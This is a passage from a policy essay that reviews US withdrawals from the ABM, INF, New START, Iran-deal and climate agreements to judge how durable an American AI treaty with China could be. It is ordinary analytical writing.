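On 13 December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty in six months, and it left on 13 June 2002. The State Department sent diplomatic notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprinted. The department said in them that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that relations with Russia had become cooperative. The extraordinary events it cited were the spread of weapons of mass destruction to other states and to "non-state entities", some of them willing to use such weapons against the United States, and the development of long-range missiles by several states. Bush (2001) said in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that he would not keep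 the country in a treaty that prevented effective defences against terrorists and "rogue states".

It is hard to see these as extraordinary events in the usual sense. The Soviet Union had dissolved ten years before, and missile technology had been spreading gradually. Senator Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that terrorists were more likely to use planes or ships than long-range missiles, and that the defences the treaty would have blocked were "mere concepts that are years away", as the Arms Control Association reported. But Article XV left the judgment to the withdrawing party, and Russia did not challenge the legality of the withdrawal.

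The administration was open about its plan to withdraw. Bush had discussed the treaty with Vladimir Putin for months, and he reportedly telephoned him on 7 December to warn him that an announcement was imminent. He then served the full notice period. The reasons for the withdrawal should worry a rival more, because neither Russian compliance nor better relations would have kept the United States in the treaty. Washington accused Moscow of no violation, and it cited better relations with Russia as a reason the treaty had become unnecessary.

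The inequality from the first section helps explain the timing. By 2001 American officials placed less value on mutual restraint (V) because they worried less about an arms race with Russia. They also saw more to gain from breaking free (T) because they wanted a defence against countries with only a few missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, the treaty stood in their way because, although it permitted a fixed system on land, it barred the parties from giving other missiles and radars the ability to stop strategic missiles, and from testing them for that purpose.

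### No vote in Congress

Bush did not ask Congress to approve the withdrawal. On 6 June 2002 Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, offered a resolution in the House of Representatives calling on the president to seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it then, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against his ruling. In the Senate, Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a debate, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. Reed was the only senator to speak about the treaty on the floor the day it lapsed. The Senate had been more protective of its role in 1979, when it voted 59 to 35 for language in a resolution requiring its involvement in ending mutual defence treaties, though the resolution never reached a final vote.

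Dennis Kucinich and 31 other House members sued two days before the withdrawal took effect. They argued that a president cannot end a treaty alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone, because the Constitution makes both part of the supreme law of the land. In *Kucinich v. Bush*, Judge John Bates dismissed the case on 30 December 2002 without ruling on that argument. He held that any injury was to Congress as an institution, so individual members had no standing to sue. He also found the reasoning of four justices in *Goldwater v. Carter* compelling and treated the ending of a treaty as a political question, which courts do not decide. The Arms Control Association reported that the plaintiffs decided not to appeal.

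Bates pointed out that Congress had other means. It could have refused to fund missile defences or banned their deployment by statute, and the Senate could have rejected the president's nominees or his other treaties. Congress as a body had not even registered disapproval. For a rival, that inaction probably matters more than the legal doctrine. A majority had cared enough about the treaty in 1987 to restrict the president's tests, but by 2002 too few members cared enough to hold a debate.

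One of these remedies, withholding funds, would be weaker for AI. Reagan and Bush both needed public money for missile defence, so Congress could have stopped the work by refusing to provide it. Private companies pay for most large AI training runs, so if a president left an AI treaty, Congress could not stop those runs that way. It would have to pass a law prohibiting them, probably with enough votes to override a veto.

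### How Russia and China responded

Putin said that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, and the White House welcomed his statement the same day in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). When Bush announced the withdrawal, he repeated a pledge to cut American deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. In 2002 he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which set that range for both countries. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an earlier agreement to reduce strategic weapons, but START II had never entered into force. The two arsenals continued to shrink for some years, although critics had feared a new arms race.

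The larger harms, if the withdrawal caused them, came later. Putin eventually presented new Russian nuclear weapons, built to get past missile defences, as a response to the withdrawal. The theory behind the treaty would predict this. But Russia's government may have wanted the weapons anyway and used the withdrawal as a convenient justification, and nobody can know what it would have built if the treaty had stayed in place. If Putin's account is even partly true, the withdrawal left later presidents with a problem that Bush did not have to face. This matters for any promise meant to be permanent, because a president deciding whether to withdraw may count only the part of C that falls within his own term.

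China was not a party to the treaty and was not among the four governments that received formal notice of the withdrawal. Yet it had reason to value the treaty, since a modest American defence that Russia could easily overwhelm might stop much of a small Chinese retaliatory strike. Analysts disagree about how far the withdrawal explains the later growth of China's nuclear forces. Some regard American defences as a main cause, because more warheads would restore Beijing's confidence that some would get through. Others think China would have expanded its forces anyway as it grew richer and its rivalry with the United States deepened. The fastest growth came roughly two decades after the withdrawal, which counts against a simple causal link. A delayed effect is still possible, since the defences also took years to build and Chinese planners had to guess how good they would become.

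### New technology and outside states

Relying on the treaty served the Soviet Union, and then Russia, fairly well. The United States kept to the treaty's limits for almost thirty years, through four changes of party in the White House, and gave lawful notice before withdrawing. A similar record might satisfy China if it wanted an AI agreement mainly to buy time for safety research. It would not be enough for a limit that has to last as long as the danger does. The Senate's consent in 1972 did not oblige Bush to consult anyone before he gave notice in 2001, less than a year after the fourth change of party.

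Finke considers the ABM Treaty similar to an AI agreement because both limit existing and future technology and require countries to give up a possible military advantage. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, that advantage was small. The United States soon dismantled its one permitted system because it saw little value in it. The temptation to abandon the limits grew when Reagan came to believe in space weapons, and again when Bush wanted to build defences against smaller states. An AI treaty would face the same pressure from the start, since researchers would keep finding better uses for the computing power it allowed, and the gain from exceeding the limit could rise every year.

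States outside the agreement would be the other recurring problem. The countries Bush cited in 2001 had no arsenals comparable to America's or Russia's, but the prospect that they might acquire long-range missiles was enough for the United States to withdraw. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause for an AI agreement largely because an outsider might catch up. If no outsider could, Finke would omit the clause, partly because states' use of such clauses has been controversial. Including every country able to build advanced AI would therefore remove the most plausible excuse for leaving, but not every excuse, because the United States also cited non-state groups in its notes of 2001.

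In 2002 Russia had far longer than the formal six months to respond, because the defences that the treaty had forbidden would take years to build. China might not have that protection under an AI treaty, since a country that left with its chips and data centres already in place could start a larger training run on the day its notice expired.

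## The 2019 withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

In 2019 the United States withdrew from another treaty of unlimited duration, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty). Unlike in 2002, it accused Russia of violating the treaty. If that was the real reason for leaving, a rival that kept to an agreement could expect the United States to do the same, but compliance would protect the rival much less if Washington wanted to leave anyway.

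### What the treaty banned

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with several warheads, which strengthened its nuclear forces facing Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to station American missiles in Western Europe while negotiating for limits. The talks made progress after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985, and he and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*). Missiles launched from ships and aircraft remained legal. The Senate consented on 27 May 1988 by 93 votes to 5 (The Reagan Vision, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF)*), and the treaty entered into force five days later.

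By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Crews blew up unarmed missiles, burned their stages or cut them in half, and each country could send inspectors to watch.

The treaty's ban had no time limit, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. Each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2017). After the inspections ended, the parties still had satellites to monitor each other and a joint commission where they could argue about compliance. Inspections after 2001 might still have missed a new missile, since the treaty allowed them only at designated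 sites, but they would have given the two governments more shared evidence.

An AI agreement would need inspections that last as long as its limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume that the parties will not trust each other, so verification is central to their draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their plan, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to AI chips.

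### The 9M729 missile

The treaty ended over a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO countries call the SSC-8. The American government raised the missile with Congress in 2011 and with Moscow in 2013, after it became clear that Russia meant to launch it from the ground. In July 2014 Barack Obama's administration formally found Russia in violation, and the State Department repeated the finding every year through 2018. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed that Russia had deployed the missile. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts three battalions in the field and a fourth at a training site.

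Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had allegedly developed the 9M729 missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher on land if the country planned to deploy it on ships or aircraft. It also allowed tests from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Coats said Russia did both with the same missile. Either test could pass as legal, but in his account the two together gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile that could fly a prohibited distance. A limit on AI training would have a similar weakness if a developer could combine the results of several permitted training runs into a system that the limit was meant to prevent.

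Russia at first denied that the missile existed. It later acknowledged the missile but said that it could not fly far enough to break the treaty and that no test had shown otherwise. Russia also made three accusations against the United States: that launchers at American missile-defence sites in Europe could fire cruise missiles, that target missiles used in American defence tests resembled banned ones, and that armed drones were equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles.

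Outsiders had no easy way to check the central charge. The United States did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, and it relied on classified briefings to persuade its allies. China would have to consider how it could respond if an American government similarly accused it of having a secret data centre. Even if China were innocent, it might be unable to show this without opening sites that the agreement did not cover.

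### From announcement to exit

In December 2017 Donald Trump's administration announced a strategy to bring Russia back into compliance through diplomacy, economic penalties on companies that had worked on the missile, and research on an American equivalent. On 20 October 2018 Trump said he would "terminate" the treaty. The announcement seemed to surprise NATO allies, and many of them voiced concern.

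On 4 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in "material breach" and gave it 60 days to comply. The same day, the NATO allies stated for the first time that Russia had violated the treaty, but they did not comment on his ultimatum. Ten days later a Russian foreign ministry official said Moscow was ready to discuss mutual inspections. American and Russian officials met three more times, without result.

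On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia then suspended its own obligations, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Pompeo said that Russia was "solely responsible" and that NATO fully supported the decision.

Russia later offered a moratorium on deploying missiles the treaty had banned. Surf Wiki's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists a Russian withdrawal on 4 August 2025, which appears to mark the end of the moratorium.

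### Cheating or pretext

The history of the American complaint supports the view that Washington left because Russia cheated. A Democratic administration found Russia in violation, a Republican one repeated the finding, and the United States left five years after the original finding. *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty background and overview* (Johnson and Pentz, 2017) reports that Pentagon and State Department spokespeople were still saying in November 2017 that the treaty served American security. An administration that only wanted an excuse to leave could have cited the Russian deployment that Selva had confirmed that March.

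The evidence that Russian cheating was a pretext for the withdrawal mostly concerns China. China was not a party to the treaty and had built up many missiles in the prohibited range, and Trump cited China as well as Russian cheating when he announced that he would leave. The day after the exit, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that he wanted conventional missiles of this kind in Asia "sooner rather than later". New missiles in Asia would not be an obvious response to a Russian violation that mainly threatened Europe. Congress had already authorised money to develop one missile in the prohibited range, and for 2020 the Pentagon requested nearly $100 million for three systems that exceeded the treaty's limits.

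The United States could also have suspended the treaty without withdrawing from it. In its defence bill for 2019, Congress had said that the country was "legally entitled to suspend" the treaty, in whole or in part, while Russia was in material breach. A suspension would have let the United States develop its own missiles while Russia cheated, and the ban would have applied again if Russia stopped. A full withdrawal was more useful to an administration that wanted the missiles whatever Russia did. One might reply that after five years of Russian denials few American officials expected Russia to stop, so there was little practical difference between suspending the treaty and leaving it.

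Russia's violation and China's missiles probably both mattered, because neither had been enough to make the United States withdraw before. The Obama administration knew about the violation and stayed in the treaty. China's missiles were not new either, as Moscow had complained since the mid-2000s that the treaty denied Russia weapons that neighbours such as China were acquiring. In the terms of the first section, Russia's deployment reduced the value of mutual restraint (V), since only the United States was still restraining itself. China's arsenal increased the gain from leaving (T), and the allies' agreement that Russia was at fault reduced the political cost (C).

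Russia's cheating made it much easier for the United States to leave. If Russia had complied, Trump could have cited only China's missiles to justify withdrawal to European allies, who feared Russia's more. That might have delayed or prevented the exit. But the United States had left the ABM Treaty even though Russia was complying with it, and later presidents would still have been tempted to deploy missiles in Asia.

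Russia's earlier complaints about China also show that pressure from a state outside an agreement affects both sides. That pressure may lead one member to cheat before it leads another to leave.

### New START and its fixed term

Unlike the INF Treaty, New START had an expiry date. Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and would have lapsed ten years later, 16 days after Joe Biden took office, but Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it by five years.

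In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He accused NATO of seeking to attack Russian nuclear facilities and said that Russia and the United States had signed their earlier treaties at a time of trust that had since ended. Russian officials later said that Moscow would still observe the treaty's numerical limits but would stop carrying out other parts of it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree on Need for New Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2026).

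In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered. "If it expires, it expires," he said in January 2026. "We'll just do a better agreement." The treaty expired on 5 February.

The administration had substantive objections to the treaty. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department noted that it did not cover China or tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms that Russia regards as its answer to NATO's conventional strength. Banker's *САЩ определиха условие за нов договор за ядрения арсенал* (2026) reported that Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and said Russia had seriously violated it. Putin's offer would also have kept the limits without the inspections that let the United States verify them.

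Party politics may have contributed. Dmitry Suslov, a Moscow scholar interviewed in Sputnik's *Why is Сlinching New START Replacement 'Absolutely Unlikely Anytime Soon?* (2026), thought that prolonging a treaty Obama had signed and Biden had extended would have looked bad for Trump. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in blaming Washington. Suslov also gave a reason that has little to do with party, saying that many Americans, above all Republicans, now considered the limits harmful because the United States had to deter Russia and China at the same time.

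The United States broke no promise when New START lapsed, since it had promised nothing beyond that date. The expiry still matters for how negotiators should write an AI agreement, because a fixed-term treaty ends if the president does nothing, while a treaty with no end date stays in force. New START reached the end of its term twice, and each time the result depended on who was president that month. A government that wanted a lasting limit on AI should therefore prefer a treaty with no end date, even one with an exit clause, to a series of renewals.

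### Nuclear talks by December 2026

American and Russian officials met in Abu Dhabi as New START expired. Axios reported that they were close to an informal understanding to observe its terms for at least six months while they discussed a successor, although both presidents still had to approve it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported "handshake deal" and saw little agreement about what a successor would contain. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed only that both sides saw a need for early talks and would act responsibly. He said it was hard to imagine how they could extend the limits informally.

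The talks did not follow. In August, six months after the expiry, a source told Kommersant that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. Washington also insisted on including China, and Moscow wanted any deal to count British and French weapons.

China had long refused to join because it had far fewer warheads. Its arsenal has grown from between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 to more than 600 in 2026, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). The United States has roughly 4,000. A common ceiling would require deep American cuts or allow a large Chinese build-up, and a freeze would leave China permanently behind. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face a milder form of this problem, since a common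 ceiling would still leave the United States with the better systems it had already built.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held the first summit of American, Russian and Chinese leaders in Shenzhen. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It added that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration is only a political commitment, and it set no limits, no date for talks and no means of verification. Putin said afterwards that the leaders had not set an ambitious goal and that nothing compelled them to comply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump says deal on denuclearisation ‘hard to do psychologically’*.

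Trump told Reuters on his way home that he loved the idea of limits but that they were "a very hard thing for me as a president to do". He said China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. Russia's Sergei Ryabkov said the next day that the leaders' formula could be a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, whether between two parties or three.

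China's position may have softened slightly. Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China would negotiate, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Ryabkov thought Beijing's position was unchanged. China and the United States had last met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue those talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

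## The Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement, made without a Senate treaty vote

The Senate voted on the test-ban, ABM and INF treaties. In 2015 Barack Obama's administration helped negotiate two agreements of similar importance, one on Iran's nuclear programme and one on climate change, and submitted neither to the Senate as a treaty. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from both during his first term. A president who wanted an AI agreement with China but could not find 67 senators to support it would probably have to offer an agreement of the same kind.

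### Why the Iran deal was not a treaty

In July 2015 Iran reached the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted long-term limits on its nuclear work, and inspections to check them, in return for relief from sanctions. That month John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told a U.S. House hearing that Iran previously had 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and enough material for 10 to 12 bombs. Under the deal it would remove two-thirds of the centrifuges, give up most of the material and fill the core of a reactor at Arak with concrete.

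The Iran deal was only a political commitment. When Mike Pompeo, then a Republican congressman, asked why his copy had no signatures, the State Department replied that the deal was "not a treaty or an executive agreement". The department expected it to succeed because inspectors would watch Iran and the United States could bring back its sanctions. Weybrecht (2015), in *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, explains that Obama could give Iran what it wanted without Congress because existing American laws allowed the president to waive sanctions. The same laws allowed the next president to stop waiving them. The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal in a partly binding resolution, but the resolution did not oblige the United States to lift its own sanctions.

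At the same hearing, a congressman asked Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry answered that getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible" and that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, quoted the exchange in a letter to Trump (Senator Cruz's office, 2020) and argued that Obama had avoided the Senate only because he knew he would lose there. Groves (2015), in *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate*, similarly complained that the administration had chosen a non-treaty form for convenience.

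Joe Biden, then vice-president, gave a more principled defence. He pointed out that earlier presidents had recognised the government in Beijing and ended the Vietnam War without Congress's approval, and that Obama had recently agreed with Russia to remove Syria's chemical weapons in the same way. These precedents show that Obama was free to choose a political commitment. Kerry's remark is better evidence of why Obama chose one, because Kerry was defending the deal and had no reason to invent an embarrassing motive.

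Congress secured a chance to stop the deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act gave it 60 days to examine the text, during which Obama could not waive sanctions. Congress could then endorse the deal, reject it or do nothing, as The Forward's *John Kerry Says Rejecting Deal Gives Iran ‘Fast Track’ to Bomb* explained. A rejection would have taken away Obama's power to waive most of the sanctions, and Kerry said the deal would then die. But Obama could veto a rejection, and opponents would have needed two-thirds of both houses to override him, so 34 senators could save the deal, the same number that could have blocked a treaty.

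Opponents failed to get Congress to reject the deal, and it went ahead. Weybrecht stresses that the Act only delayed the waivers and did not authorise the deal. Members who opposed the deal had therefore never consented to it, and a later president who left it would not be overturning a decision by Congress.

### The letter from 47 senators

On 9 March 2015, four months before the deal, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They noted that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of the senators would remain much longer, "perhaps decades". They said they would treat any deal that Congress had not approved as an agreement between Obama and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen". *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*, from Cotton's office, lists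 the signatories, including Marco Rubio, now secretary of state. There were 13 more of them than the number needed to block a treaty.

Biden replied that the letter gave other countries the false and dangerous impression that the president could not deliver on American commitments. But Jacobson, a fact-checker at PolitiFact, rated the senators' claim about the next president "mostly true", and it turned out to be a more accurate prediction of the deal's future than Biden's assurance. Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was one of seven Republican senators who had declined to sign the letter. He wanted instead to find 67 votes for something that would affect the outcome.

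Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, answered the senators' letter by saying that international law governs relations between states and that a government may not use its domestic law to excuse breaking an obligation. A president who revoked the deal would commit "a blatant violation of international law", he said in a statement reprinted in The Iran Primer's *GOP Letter and Responses*. His argument would have been strong if the deal had been legally binding, but Iran then accepted a political commitment and so gave up most of that legal claim. Zarif also told senior clerics that the letter showed Iran could not trust the United States. Khamenei said the senators had officially announced that the commitment would be void once Obama's government left office.

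Iran's leaders therefore knew the risk and took the deal anyway. They would get relief from sanctions soon after completing their first steps, so they could benefit even if the deal did not last. The deal also let Iran stop performing its side, "in whole or in part", if the sanctions returned. Kerry said Iran had asked for this because it feared what Congress might do. Jacob Lew, the treasury secretary, expected Congress to wait eight years or more before repealing the sanctions, so until then the relief would depend on presidential waivers.

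### The withdrawal of May 2018

At the July hearing, Lois Frankel, a Florida Democrat, asked Kerry whether a future president could refuse to abide by the deal. "Absolutely," he said, but he predicted that none would if the deal was working. He assumed that later presidents would value continued restraint (V in the first section) as highly as he did, but many Republicans did not. Dan Coats, who had not signed the letter, said in 2015 that he would reject any deal whose limits expired.

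Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and he restored the sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The United States left even though the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the deal, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. It had also left the ABM Treaty while the other side was complying.

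Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then exceeded them in stages. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The deal's limit was 3.67 per cent, and a typical weapon uses uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. American officials said they could not give one.

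China experienced this directly as a party to the deal, and it had agreed to lead the redesign of the Arak reactor. If an American president offered China a political commitment on AI, Chinese officials might copy Iran's approach and accept only limits they could quickly undo. For example, they might agree to switch off chips under inspection but refuse to destroy them. That would protect China if the next president withdrew, but it would also leave both countries able to resume a race within days, which a lasting limit is meant to prevent.

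### In and out of the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 aims to keep global warming well below 2°C. Unlike the Iran deal, it is binding under international law, although each country sets the emissions targets in its own plan. Countries are expected to make their plans more ambitious every five years.

The Senate had long been hostile to this kind of agreement. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records a 95-to-0 vote for a resolution setting conditions for any agreement on greenhouse gases, and no president ever submitted that year's Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. In November 2015 a resolution called on Obama to submit the Paris Agreement to the Senate. According to Cruz, it had 34 sponsors, just enough to block a treaty.

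Obama joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, without a Senate vote. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that he relied on an older climate treaty that the Senate had approved in 1992. Biden later did the same. The United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025) gives the dates of the second withdrawal, and the 21st Century Chronicle gives those of the signature, first exit and re-entry.

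| Date | Event | President |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | The United States signs the agreement | Obama |
| 3 September 2016 | It formally joins | Obama |
| 4 November 2020 | Its first withdrawal takes effect | Trump |
| 20 January 2021 | Biden signs the document to rejoin on his first day in office | Biden |
| 19 February 2021 | The United States is a party again | Biden |
| 27 January 2025 | It gives notice of a second withdrawal | Trump |
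| 27 January 2026 | The second withdrawal takes effect | Trump |

None of these steps needed a vote. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) classifies the Paris Agreement as a sole executive agreement, so each president could act alone. To rejoin, Biden only had to send the United Nations a document, which took effect after 30 days.

The first exit took much longer than the second because a country cannot give notice until it has been a party to the Paris Agreement for three years, and must then wait another year. The agreement took effect for the United States on 4 November 2016, days before Trump was elected. The earliest he could leave was 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Biden, and the United States was outside for only 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed, so Trump could give notice immediately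 and leave a year later.

A similar waiting period could be useful in an AI agreement because, if it began just before a presidential election, it could keep the United States formally bound through almost all of the next president's term. But formal membership does not ensure compliance. The United States skipped the annual climate talks in Brazil in 2025, while it was still a party. Biden's administration had promised to cut American emissions by 61 to 66 per cent by 2035, but under Trump the country is no longer trying to reduce them, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). A waiting period in an AI agreement would therefore mean little without a domestic law requiring compliance.

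The United States was out of the Paris Agreement for 107 days before it rejoined in 2021, and its absence did not change the climate much. A gap that long in an AI agreement might let a company finish a training run that the agreement had prohibited, and the new system would still exist after the United States rejoined.

### Leaving the UN climate convention

Countries negotiated both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under an older treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. President George H. W. Bush signed it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The Senate consented without opposition on 7 October, and Bush signed the instrument of ratification six days later. In *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*, Bush (1992) noted that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify.

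Trump stayed in the convention throughout his first term, but on 7 January 2026 he ordered the government to withdraw from it and dozens of other international bodies. Rubio said that the United States would stop lending legitimacy to institutions that were irrelevant to its interests or conflicted with them, according to Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*. Trump's memorandum defined leaving a UN body as ceasing to participate in it or fund it, so it was unclear at first whether he meant a legal withdrawal. The United States resolved this by giving formal notice on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026). Its withdrawal, the first by any country, takes effect a year later.

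Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, called the withdrawal illegal because only the Senate could withdraw from a treaty it had approved. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations* reports that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, made a similar argument and was considering legal action. A lawsuit would face the same obstacles that defeated the challenges over Taiwan and the ABM Treaty. Nevitt and Patel expect the courts to stay out again, although they note that scholars still dispute how far the president's power to withdraw extends to treaties with many parties and continuing obligations.

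If a court did consider the question, it would probably use a test Justice Robert Jackson set out in 1952. He argued that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and uncertain when Congress has not expressed a view, which Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Opponents of the withdrawal can cite the Senate's consent to the convention in 1992 and the money Congress has since provided for work under it. The president's lawyers can reply that a vote from 1992 does not show what Congress wants now, and that Congress has passed no law against leaving. Nevitt and Patel think the president has the stronger argument.

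Congress also tried to restrain a withdrawal in 2019, when it required four months' notice before the government began to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly observation aircraft over one another's territory. Justice Department lawyers advised that the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive authority, and the United States left in 2020. A vote in Congress might not have kept the United States in the climate convention either. Republicans held both houses in January 2026, and Freedman and her colleagues assumed those majorities would have backed Trump, though Democrats in the Senate could have tried to filibuster.

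### Whether a later president could rejoin

A president elected in 2028 could rejoin the convention 90 days after sending the necessary document to the United Nations. Rejoining the Paris Agreement would take another 30 days, because only members of the convention can belong to it. A president who acted on the first day in office could be back in both by late May 2029, as long as American law did not require a new Senate vote.

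Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the Senate's 1992 resolution still authorises the president to rejoin the UN climate convention, because leaving a treaty does not cancel the Senate's consent to it. Nevitt and Patel agree, noting that the resolution has no expiry date and does not require uninterrupted membership. They add that if a president can leave without the Senate, a later one should be able to use the consent it has already given. Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* takes the same view and lists other routes: a president could ask the Senate again, ask both houses for ordinary approval, or perhaps join on presidential authority alone.

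Others think that the withdrawal ended the effect of the Senate's 1992 consent, so a president would need another two-thirds vote to rejoin. Grist's *Trump just took his most dramatic step yet against global climate action* describes such a vote as unlikely and predicts that opponents would sue if a president rejoined without one. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, regards the question as unsettled, according to Gustin's *Legal scholars debate whether Trump can actually withdraw from climate treaties*. The courts' reluctance to decide such cases would probably help a president who wanted to rejoin, as it has helped presidents who wanted to leave. Congress could still prevent a president from rejoining by passing a law that cancelled the 1992 consent.

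If Galbraith is right, the Senate's consent to an AI treaty would still be useful to a rival after the United States withdrew. Any later president could rejoin without another Senate vote, even in the first months of a term. But the other parties would have to want the United States back, and China might not if American companies had built systems that the treaty prohibited while the United States was out.

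For now the United States is still formally a party to the convention, but it takes no part in it. Trump sent no delegation to the annual talks in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Nineteen members of Congress planned to go on their own, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026). At the talks, the delegation said it hoped to rebuild the country's credibility, according to Berwyn's *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (2026). Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and the Congress they will control meets in January 2027, before the withdrawal takes effect. That Congress could still make the kind of formal objection that mattered to Lewis Powell in the Taiwan case.

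### Party control and Senate consent

The Iran deal and the Paris Agreement both lost American support the first time the other party won the presidency. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement when a Democrat won and left again when Trump returned to office. Nevitt and Patel conclude that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on American commitments that may disappear with each new administration. Their conclusion fits these two agreements but is too strong for the climate convention, which survived five changes of party in the White House and Trump's entire first term before he gave notice of withdrawal.

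The Senate's consent may be one reason the convention lasted longer. Another is that the convention required very little. American negotiators had insisted that its aim of returning emissions to their 1990 level not be legally binding, so a president who disliked climate policy gained almost nothing by leaving. A ceiling on AI training would restrict some of the country's largest companies every year, so a president who opposed it would have far more reason to abandon it.

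The convention also shows how much support for a treaty can change after the vote. No senator opposed it in 1992, but opposition to climate action has since become a core Republican position. Ten years into an AI treaty, Chinese officials would learn more about its prospects from what both American parties were saying about it than from the original Senate vote.

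## Chemical and biological weapons, which the United States gave up and has not taken back

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. He needed neither a treaty nor a vote in Congress, so any later president could have reversed the decision. None has, although the White House has changed parties eight times since. The United States gave up chemical weapons more slowly, through a treaty, and has not resumed that programme either. These two cases are the best evidence that an American renunciation can last, but their value as precedents for AI depends on why they lasted.

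### Nixon's decision

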